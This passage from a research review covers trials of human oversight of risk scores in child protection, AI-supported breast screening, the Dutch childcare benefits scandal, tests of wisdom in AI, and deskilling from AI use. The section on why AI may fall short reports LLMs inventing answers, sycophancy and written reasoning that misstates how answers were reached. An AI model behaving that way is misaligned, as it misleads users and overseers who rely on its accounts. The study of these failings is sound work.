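Letting the software decide by itself would have been illegal, because it would have ignored some reports that the agency had to investigate. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They supposed that the software would have investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and compared this list with the choices of teams that had no score:

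- Where the software and the team agreed, the hospital records already showed the outcome.
- If the team had investigated a child whom the software would have left out, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the software.
- If the software would have investigated a child whom the team left out, they tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

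Teams with the score did better than this favourable estimate of the software alone, unless a visit has an implausibly large benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the software together outperformed either alone. The evidence leans that way, because the teams did better even under assumptions that favour the software. But the software was designed without access to the caller's report, which only the workers had. A system that could also read the report would be harder to outperform.

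The results on fairness are promising but less certain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap disappeared when teams had the score, but only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black. Relying on the software alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

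A second trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and had a partly different result. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and the agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment. Workers in Colorado had used the score as a prompt to look at other information, whereas the Northampton supervisors seem to have acted on it more directly. Both approaches reduced some measure of harm, but fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because reports also depend on who is watching the family.

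### Recognising a wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of human oversight when the county hotline's risk tool displayed some wrong scores. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

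*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains, in a summary of the study, that a faulty score can lead people to act on a false alarm or miss a danger that the system fails to flag. In Allegheny County, workers used their experience and outside information to refer some children for investigation despite low scores.

They could do this because they had access to other information about the family. If the tool's data left out past reports, a worker who read the file could notice them. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can catch faults in a system's data, but weaker evidence that they can correct a system that gives the wrong answer despite having the right data, as synergy usually requires. Workers followed the tool less often when it was wrong, but this does not show that they caught most of its errors.

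### Dividing the work in breast screening

In the courts and agencies described above, software gave advice and a person decided. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI mainly to decide how much human attention each case needed. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

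*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are a better test of screening than the number of tumours it finds, because finding more harmless tumours will not reduce them.

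| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. (Despite the headline, the trial recorded fewer interval cancers.) If every scan normally needs two readings, that cut means about one scan in eight still went to two radiologists.

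In the trial, screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers and required far less work. The 12 per cent fall in these cancers could be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to demonstrate superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumours may have been slow-growing ones that would have appeared years later or never caused harm. Longer follow-up could help show how many.

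Giving every reader advice on every case adds to the work, and the benefit depends, as in the laboratory experiments, on people knowing when to overrule the advice. Dividing the work between people and AI largely avoids this. In MASAI, the system could save time without changing a radiologist's mind, as long as it was good at recognising scans for which a second reader would add little.

If the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and the score may make that radiologist less watchful. The results suggest that this did not happen often enough to cancel the benefits. But the trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show what the single radiologist adds, because it had no group in which the AI cleared low-risk scans alone.

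### The wider evidence in healthcare

MASAI is unusual in following patients for two years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. In 121 of them, researchers reported a benefit from people and AI working together. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as a success rate, because the measures ranged from correct diagnoses to whether staff liked the software, and many studies took place under controlled conditions.

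Most of the studies, 88 of them, concerned diagnosis. Only 26 dealt with choosing or planning treatment, and four of those measured what happened to patients. A better diagnosis does not help a patient if the hospital has no bed or the treatment stays the same. Strong and colleagues also found that AI often creates work that timing the task alone does not measure. Clinicians have to check its output, deal with false alarms, record their reasons and explain the system to colleagues and patients.

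Researchers have seldom tested human oversight directly. Many of the studies discuss who is responsible when AI contributes to a mistake, but few measure whether that person can prevent one. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, most asked clinicians how much they trusted the system, and only six checked whether clinicians trusted it more when it was right. Researchers have also rarely examined whether clinicians lose skills when they move from reading scans to checking an AI system's readings.

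### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review failed in a well-known case at the Dutch tax authority. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the information those officials had.

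Officials could see that an application had a high score, but not why. The reason might have been a missing document or that the applicant was not Dutch, since the model used nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Without the reasons, officials had no basis for questioning the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no useful answer.

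Officials also had little power to limit the consequences. The authority could stop payments during an investigation. If it found that a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or to prove a payment, it commonly demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom lost their savings, jobs or homes. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

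The model was only one cause of the harm. A team of human investigators flagged some of the worst-affected families to the authority, after treating all the clients of a suspect childcare agency as likely fraudsters. The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. People made or approved the harmful decisions at every stage, so the case does not show that software was worse than officials. It does show that a manual review offers little protection when the reviewer can't see the reasons for a score or soften its effects. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had other information to check a score against.

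### Green's criticism and the European rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He found that they rely on people to spot and correct a system's errors, although most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.

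Green also argues that such rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision. The software then stays in use unfixed, and junior staff who had no say in choosing it take the blame for its mistakes. Before an agency adopts a system, he would require it to prove that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

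The best evidence for keeping a person in charge comes from child protection. Workers in Colorado made better decisions with a limited score than without it, and workers in Allegheny County resisted scores that were wrong. Relying on the software alone would have lost these corrections, while unaided workers in Colorado missed more children in danger. Keeping a competent person in charge may therefore be the safest rule until there is better evidence.

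This reply rebuts the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it is much weaker against the charge of false reassurance. Oversight worked where people had independent information, time to discuss a case and real authority, and a policy that only requires an official's approval guarantees none of these. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. His proposal is harder to apply in a small agency, which might need many years to collect enough cases for a trial.

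As Strong and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output too readily. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

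These rules would have given a Dutch official better grounds for questioning a score. But Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, and does not itself set a minimum for how many errors they must catch. An agency might formally comply even though its oversight fails in practice, unless regulators ask for tests like those in Colorado.

The rules were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

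### The missing comparison with AI alone

Field evidence can reveal influences that a short experiment leaves out, such as an approaching election, a limited number of investigators or a court that refuses to correct an agency. It can also show whether staff use a system when they don't have to. In Colorado, where consulting the score was voluntary, teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of cases.

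The field evidence rarely shows how the AI would have done alone, which is its main weakness as a test of synergy. The trials in Wisconsin, Colorado and Sweden all lacked an AI-only group. Researchers can test a diagnostic AI alone by running it on the same images, but of the 67 diagnostic studies in Strong and colleagues' review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported the AI's own results. In a court or child-protection agency, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the AI had decided alone, and the answer may depend on their assumptions.

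Managers and algorithms can sometimes be compared directly, as in a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency described in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026). Managers there normally assign cases to analysts. In the trial, analysts were randomly selected to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. Using the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The researchers separately added a suggested completion date to some cases, which raised the share by about 4 points.

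The managers were therefore better than this algorithm at distributing work, while a simple aid that left the analysts in charge was useful. No managers used the algorithm's advice to assign cases, so the trial could not test whether the two together would do better than either alone. Agencies could compare people, software and the two together on many other administrative tasks where, as in this one, a mistake does much less damage than wrongly detaining a defendant and the law allows software to decide.

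## Tests of wise judgement in AI systems

Even with an accurate risk score, a court must still decide how many harmless people it may detain to prevent one violent crime. People often say that such decisions take wisdom and that humanity has too little of it. AI could make up for the shortage only if AI systems have some wisdom themselves or help people use theirs.

### The account by Johnson and colleagues

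*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) is an opinion article by eleven authors from psychology and computer science, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Igor Grossmann, who studies wisdom. They define wisdom by its function, as a set of abilities for handling "intractable" problems, which calculation alone cannot settle. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale or because the outcome may change what people want. People may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities, because conditions are changing or nothing similar has happened before. The calculation may also be too large for any computer.

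People handle such problems with object-level strategies, each of which proposes an answer. Some are heuristics (rules of thumb), such as avoiding the worst case. Others are stories about how a situation arose and where it may lead, or formal procedures such as a risk formula. These strategies often conflict, so people also need metacognitive strategies for monitoring and regulating their own thinking. They use these to find the information they lack, choose between conflicting strategies and check that the result makes sense.

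Suppose a town has 600 units of water in its reservoir and normally uses 100 a month, 40 in households and 60 on farms. Forecasters expect rain in eight months, so the town can use 75 a month. If everyone cuts by the same share, households get 30 and farms get 45. If household needs come first, households keep 40 and farms get 35. Farms need at least 40 to keep their orchards alive, so the orchards survive only under equal cuts. But if the drought lasts twelve months, the town can use only 50 a month, and the orchards die even under equal cuts because farms get just 30.

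There is no formula for how many daily showers an orchard is worth, but the council could still use the metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues list.

| Strategy | What the council might do |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognise that the forecast relies on past weather, which may be a poor guide in a changing climate |
| Considering several scenarios | Plan for a drought of twelve months as well as eight |
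| Adapting to context | Ask whether the rule from the last drought suits a town that now has more orchards |
| Deferring to expertise | Accept an agronomist's estimate of how little water the trees need |
| Seeking other perspectives | Hear from tenants and farm workers as well as landowners |
| Balancing interests | Save the orchards, let some annual crops fail and compensate the farmers who grow them |

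The council would also have to keep checking the reservoir. At 75 units a month, it should hold 375 after three months, and if it holds less, the council should cut further at once. These steps help the council avoid a plan that works only if the forecast is right, though they don't produce a provably best plan.

### Why AI may fall short

Johnson and colleagues consider metacognition the weak link in current AI. They say LLMs can sort mathematics problems by the method required and, on easier problems, can judge whether a step led in the right direction. But LLMs often invent an answer when they should say "I don't know", and they are poor at assessing their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. On the last point, Johnson and colleagues cite Cash and colleagues' *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), which tests LLMs' confidence judgements. The other three works they cite for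 these failings date from 2024, so current systems may do better.

Johnson and colleagues also give two reasons why the problem may persist. Training usually rewards a model's output rather than its reasoning, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without the thinking that led to them. LLMs also write one word or part of a word at a time, without explicit planning. The second reason is weaker because, as they note, LLMs do some planning, for instance when they rhyme, and some methods let a model write out and review its reasoning. However, the written reasoning often does not match how the model reached its answer.

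*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and adds that an AI agent with no memory between tasks cannot learn from its past failures. It also points to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Sycophancy can develop because people often reward agreement during training. An adviser to the town's largest landowner would need to consider everyone else who depends on the reservoir, even if the landowner would rather not hear about them.

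Johnson and colleagues argue that better metacognition would bring four benefits:

- **Robustness.** A system would lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations and check for implausible results.
- **Explainability.** Justifying a decision requires some account of how one reached it.
- **Cooperation.** A system would take better account of what its partners know, what they want and whether they can rely on its promises.
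- **Safety.** A system that allows for conflicting values and its own errors is less likely to pursue a badly specified goal to extremes.

Some researchers would rather teach AI good strategies than align it with one set of values, because people disagree about values and current ones may be mistaken.

This argument relies on an analogy with people, and parts of the analogy are weak. People keep promises partly out of guilt and concern for their reputation, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not share these emotions. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether people observe their own reasoning or make up a plausible story afterwards. If the second view is right and applies to AI, better metacognition would make its explanations more useful but not more truthful.

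### Confidence and abstention

Suppose an LLM writes a report advising the town. Researchers could ask readers to rate the report, which would measure whether it sounds wise, but an eloquent report can recommend a bad plan. They could test whether the choice was wise by comparing the recommended plan with one that experts chose. They could also judge the outcome by waiting to see whether the water lasts and the residents accept the result. However, a sensible plan can fail in an exceptional drought, so researchers would need many towns to judge an adviser by outcomes.

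The easiest part of wisdom to test is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, because researchers can compare a system's confidence with its results. If a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, a system that is right with probability p should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75 per cent. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty.

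Suppose one system answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 80 right, while another abstains on 20, gets 75 right and 5 wrong. The first is more accurate, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, it scores 20 and the second scores 60. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), an evaluation of LLM agents that face conflicting information, makes the same distinction in its title.

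The forecasting contests show that AI can estimate the probabilities of some events well, but the leading system on ForecastBench combines several LLMs, so its score is weak evidence of how well a single chatbot forecasts. In Shi and colleagues' study, an LLM's confidence was a poor predictor of its errors.

A wise adviser would also need to say why it is unsure. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether LLMs can distinguish uncertainty in the data from gaps in their own knowledge. If nobody can predict the rain, the town's council should keep a reserve, but if the LLM merely lacks a figure for the depth of the local wells, someone should look it up.

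Johnson and colleagues regard calibration tests as too narrow to measure wisdom. Researchers can check forecasts of rain against the weather, but they have no similar way to check 70 per cent confidence that orchards matter more than gardens.

### Ratings of wise reasoning

Psychologists also score wisdom in people with the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, described in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022). Participants think aloud about a difficult problem, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Raters score their answers on knowledge of the relevant facts, knowledge of how to proceed, attention to the person's stage of life, tolerance of different values, and the ability to recognise and manage uncertainty.

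Johnson and colleagues propose giving LLMs new, detailed problems of this kind and having experts score the answers, but they report no results. The answers are hard to judge because an LLM has learned from a vast amount of text in which people express humility and consider other points of view, so it can reproduce such language whether or not it affects the recommendation.

Automated scoring can make this worse. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used an AI evaluator that gave 15 per cent of the marks for "wisdom depth", 15 per cent for an empathetic tone and 10 per cent for acknowledging uncertainty. Its instructions were to look for philosophical understanding and nuanced perspectives, which are mainly qualities of the writing.

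*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compares LLMs with experts who assess neurodevelopmental disorders. The LLMs described themselves as much humbler, averaging 41.4 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility compared with the experts' 29.0. But in both groups, higher scores did not go with decisions that better matched the assessor's own view of how well a patient functioned.

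General questionnaires are a poor guide to people's wisdom too. A study of 4,463 people, *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, found that when people rated their own wisdom in general, self-deception and a wish to make a good impression biased their answers. Questions about how they reasoned in a particular situation largely avoided these biases. But people were only modestly consistent from one situation to another, so a single test does little to predict how someone will handle the next problem.

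### Choices in social and moral problems

LLMs do well when a test has an answer key. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five standard emotional intelligence tests to six LLMs, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The LLMs averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original validation studies. In a 2024 study, five chatbots and 276 people chose the best and worst responses to 12 social situations, and their choices were scored against a key from 109 experts. The chatbots did better overall, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*.

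These tests score a model's choices, so they are better evidence of wise judgement than ratings of its prose. But an answer key requires consensus on the right answer, and wisdom in Johnson and colleagues' sense matters most where there is no consensus. The scores therefore suggest that LLMs have learned many good rules of thumb about people, but don't show how well LLMs handle situations where two good rules conflict.

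PsyPost reports that answers from GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 to 13 moral dilemmas favoured inaction more strongly than those of a sample of 285 Americans. Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction as one possible safety strategy for AI, provided metacognition keeps it in check. That check matters in the town example because the reservoir is empty after six months if the council does nothing.

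An AI system's moral advice can also change when its developer releases a new version. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between versions towards saving more people, even if that meant sacrificing one person. The shift may or may not be an improvement, but a council that relied on the system could end up acting on different principles without having voted to change them.

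LLMs are also an imperfect guide to what people think is right. Researchers compared the moral ratings of two older models, including GPT-4o, with those of 940 people on 60 situations. The ratings correlated highly, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear differences in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good or neutral ones as better. An LLM could therefore rank the town's options correctly by popularity and still exaggerate how much residents object to the least popular one.

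### Blind comparisons of moral advice

Several studies have compared moral advice or reasoning from LLMs and people without telling the raters who wrote it. Howe and colleagues (2023) used advice columnists, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used ten pairs of texts about whether an action was wrong. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) and *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) both used The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

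| Study | LLM | Human writers | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | ChatGPT | Advice columnists | 404 and 401 people | Majority preferred ChatGPT on every measure |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Undergraduates | 299 US adults | Higher ratings for GPT-4 |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | Appiah | 900 people | Slightly higher ratings for GPT-4o |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | Appiah | 187 people, including experts | Similar usefulness ratings; 57% of choices favoured GPT-4 |

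According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in Dillion and colleagues' comparison across 50 dilemmas found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but found no significant difference in nuance. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release.

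They also recruited better-qualified raters, adding 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi) to 100 online participants and 69 business students. Some raters scored single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, while others chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. The online participants chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 per cent of the time, the experts 55.5 per cent and the students 51.3 per cent. Only the online participants' result differs significantly from an even split.

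Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts judged the two sources equally valuable, but only 11 experts chose directly between them. The confidence interval for how often a typical expert would choose GPT-4's advice runs from about 34 to 75 per cent. The result is good evidence only for the weaker claim that GPT-4's advice was not obviously inferior.

Good writing may explain part of the LLMs' success. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the ratings to style and notes that undergraduates wrote the human texts. ChatGPT kept most of its lead when Howe and colleagues shortened its answers to match the columnists' (The Decoder), so length does not fully explain the result. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, but they acknowledge that participants still judged the substance and the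 prose together.

A rater who reads one reply cannot tell whether the system would treat a similar case the same way. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) treats coherence as a separate part of ethical intelligence, alongside expertise, sensitivity and transparency. Researchers could test coherence by changing an irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as who is asking, and seeing whether the advice changes.

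In their main study, Meincke and colleagues tested whether 642 online participants would accept AI advice. One group, asked before seeing any advice, preferred ChatGPT to a human expert in 27.4 per cent of dilemmas. Other participants read advice from both and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of dilemmas when the sources were named, and in 53.7 per cent when they were hidden. Naming the sources therefore lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. The larger rise from 27.4 per cent is harder to interpret, because the first group was asked whom they would rather consult, while the others were asked which advice was more useful.

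In four fairly unemotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, the AI did worse once people had read its advice. Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answer was more abstract. Advice that describes every side of a problem well may still be of little use to someone who has to act.

None of these comparisons tracked what happened to the people who had the dilemmas, so they measure the appeal of the advice, not its consequences. Researchers can test outcomes when a problem repeats quickly, as in Koster and colleagues' common-pool game. Their AI planner gave players second chances, which looks like a wise way to treat a difficult neighbour, but it would have failed any test of how wise it sounded because it produced no text.

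### Experience, care and accountability

Some critics think no test of this kind could show that an AI system is wise. One objection is that wisdom comes from lived experience. A Scientific American essay argues that we would stop regarding someone as an expert if we learned that their knowledge came from patterns in text rather than from contact with the world. Meincke and colleagues mention scholars who hold that moral judgement requires feelings such as joy and suffering. On this view, an LLM can describe a family losing its orchard but does not understand what the loss means to them.

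In most psychological models, wisdom also requires concern for others and the common good. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such concern may be in people's own interest, because people meet the same partners again and have reputations to protect. An AI system would share this reason to care only if it also had future dealings or a reputation at stake. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise AI would share people's concern for the common good, but the evidence they cite for a link between wisdom and cooperation comes from people.

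Accountability is a different problem, because the software faces no consequences for rationing water badly, whereas councillors who do so may lose an election and have to live among the people they harmed.

A functional account such as Johnson and colleagues' requires none of these things. If a system reliably recognises what it does not know, finds the missing perspectives and chooses well between conflicting rules, it has the abilities that make up wisdom, however it acquired them. Much human wisdom is also second-hand. People who have never lived through a famine learn to keep a reserve of food because earlier generations passed the rule on.

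This is a good answer to the objection from experience, at least where the question is whether the advice is any good. If advice from a system without feelings led to better outcomes over many cases, the system's lack of feelings would be a poor reason to reject it. The reply does not answer the demand for accountability, because accountability is a relationship between those who decide and those who bear the consequences, and better judgement cannot create that relationship. One can therefore consistently believe that an AI system could be wise and that it should not govern a town.

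If wisdom requires experience or care, AI could still be a useful adviser. It could list options, raise objections and point out whom the council has forgotten to ask, while residents judge what the losses would mean. If the functional account is right, AI could in principle be a decision-maker, but it would first have to pass tests on problems without an agreed answer, and those tests would have to assess its choices and their outcomes, not only how highly people rate its prose.

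Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term, although they note that AI systems increasingly act as agents. Even when AI only gives advice, people may not think for themselves. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument.

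Whether an AI advises or decides matters most when wise people disagree. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a single ethicist's judgements. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only predict what its one trainer would recommend, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains. An AI adviser can present both views and leave the choice to the council, but an AI decision-maker has to pick one, and the residents who lose water can reasonably question its right to do so.

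## Studies of how reliance on AI changes human judgement

An AI adviser that leaves the decision to people is useful only if they can still judge its advice. To improve on a good system, people need the skill to notice its mistakes, a willingness to consider other views, and a tendency to make different mistakes from the system's. Relying on AI could weaken all three. Most experiments on human–AI decisions can't detect such changes, because they measure performance only while people have access to the system.

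Deskilling is the loss of a skill that comes from letting a machine do the work that uses it. Researchers can measure overreliance while people are using a system, but to look for deskilling they have to test people without the system.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it.

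In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have hurried, though the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.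 The detection rate also fell furthest at the centre where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had AI. A change in patients or a heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could explain the same figures if the AI made up for only part of the lost attention. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

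*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later trial in Norway had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

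| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate of finding polyps after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. The confidence intervals include a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, so a moderate loss of skill is possible. They exclude a fall as large as the 31 per cent that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, although the two studies counted different growths.

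Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of attention might disappear once people no longer expect help. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the system, since it did not improve their results. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same doctors while they use AI on some days and after it is removed.

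Some doctors may even learn from AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. However, doctors may improve over three years even without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. Their study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

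### Experiments that take the AI away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems, and the others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure giving up.

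| Results on the final problems | Solved after AI use | Solved by the control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. More of the weaker participants therefore stayed in the AI group than in the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected participants using an earlier test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

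This gap may have arisen because the AI group learned less during the session, rather than because they lost skill. By the end of the second experiment, people in the control group had just worked through 11 problems by themselves, while many of those with AI had asked it for the answers and practised less. For a student, failing to acquire a skill may matter as much as losing one, but Budzyń and colleagues feared that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience might lose skills they already had.

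The same pattern appears in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48 per cent better during practice than students without access, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI.

Results for other tasks are mixed. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found in a randomised experiment that programmers with AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it but neither harmed nor improved their performance afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer* concludes that the randomised results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

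Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who did not are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help in the second. In the third phase, which had no AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

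Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants attempted the final problems immediately after the researchers removed the AI. The researchers do not know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone whether it grows with daily use. They warn that people may gradually lose the ability and motivation to think for themselves, but this is an extrapolation. They may be right, because each use of AI could make unaided work feel slower and harder, but their experiments did not test this.

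### Advice that takes the user's side

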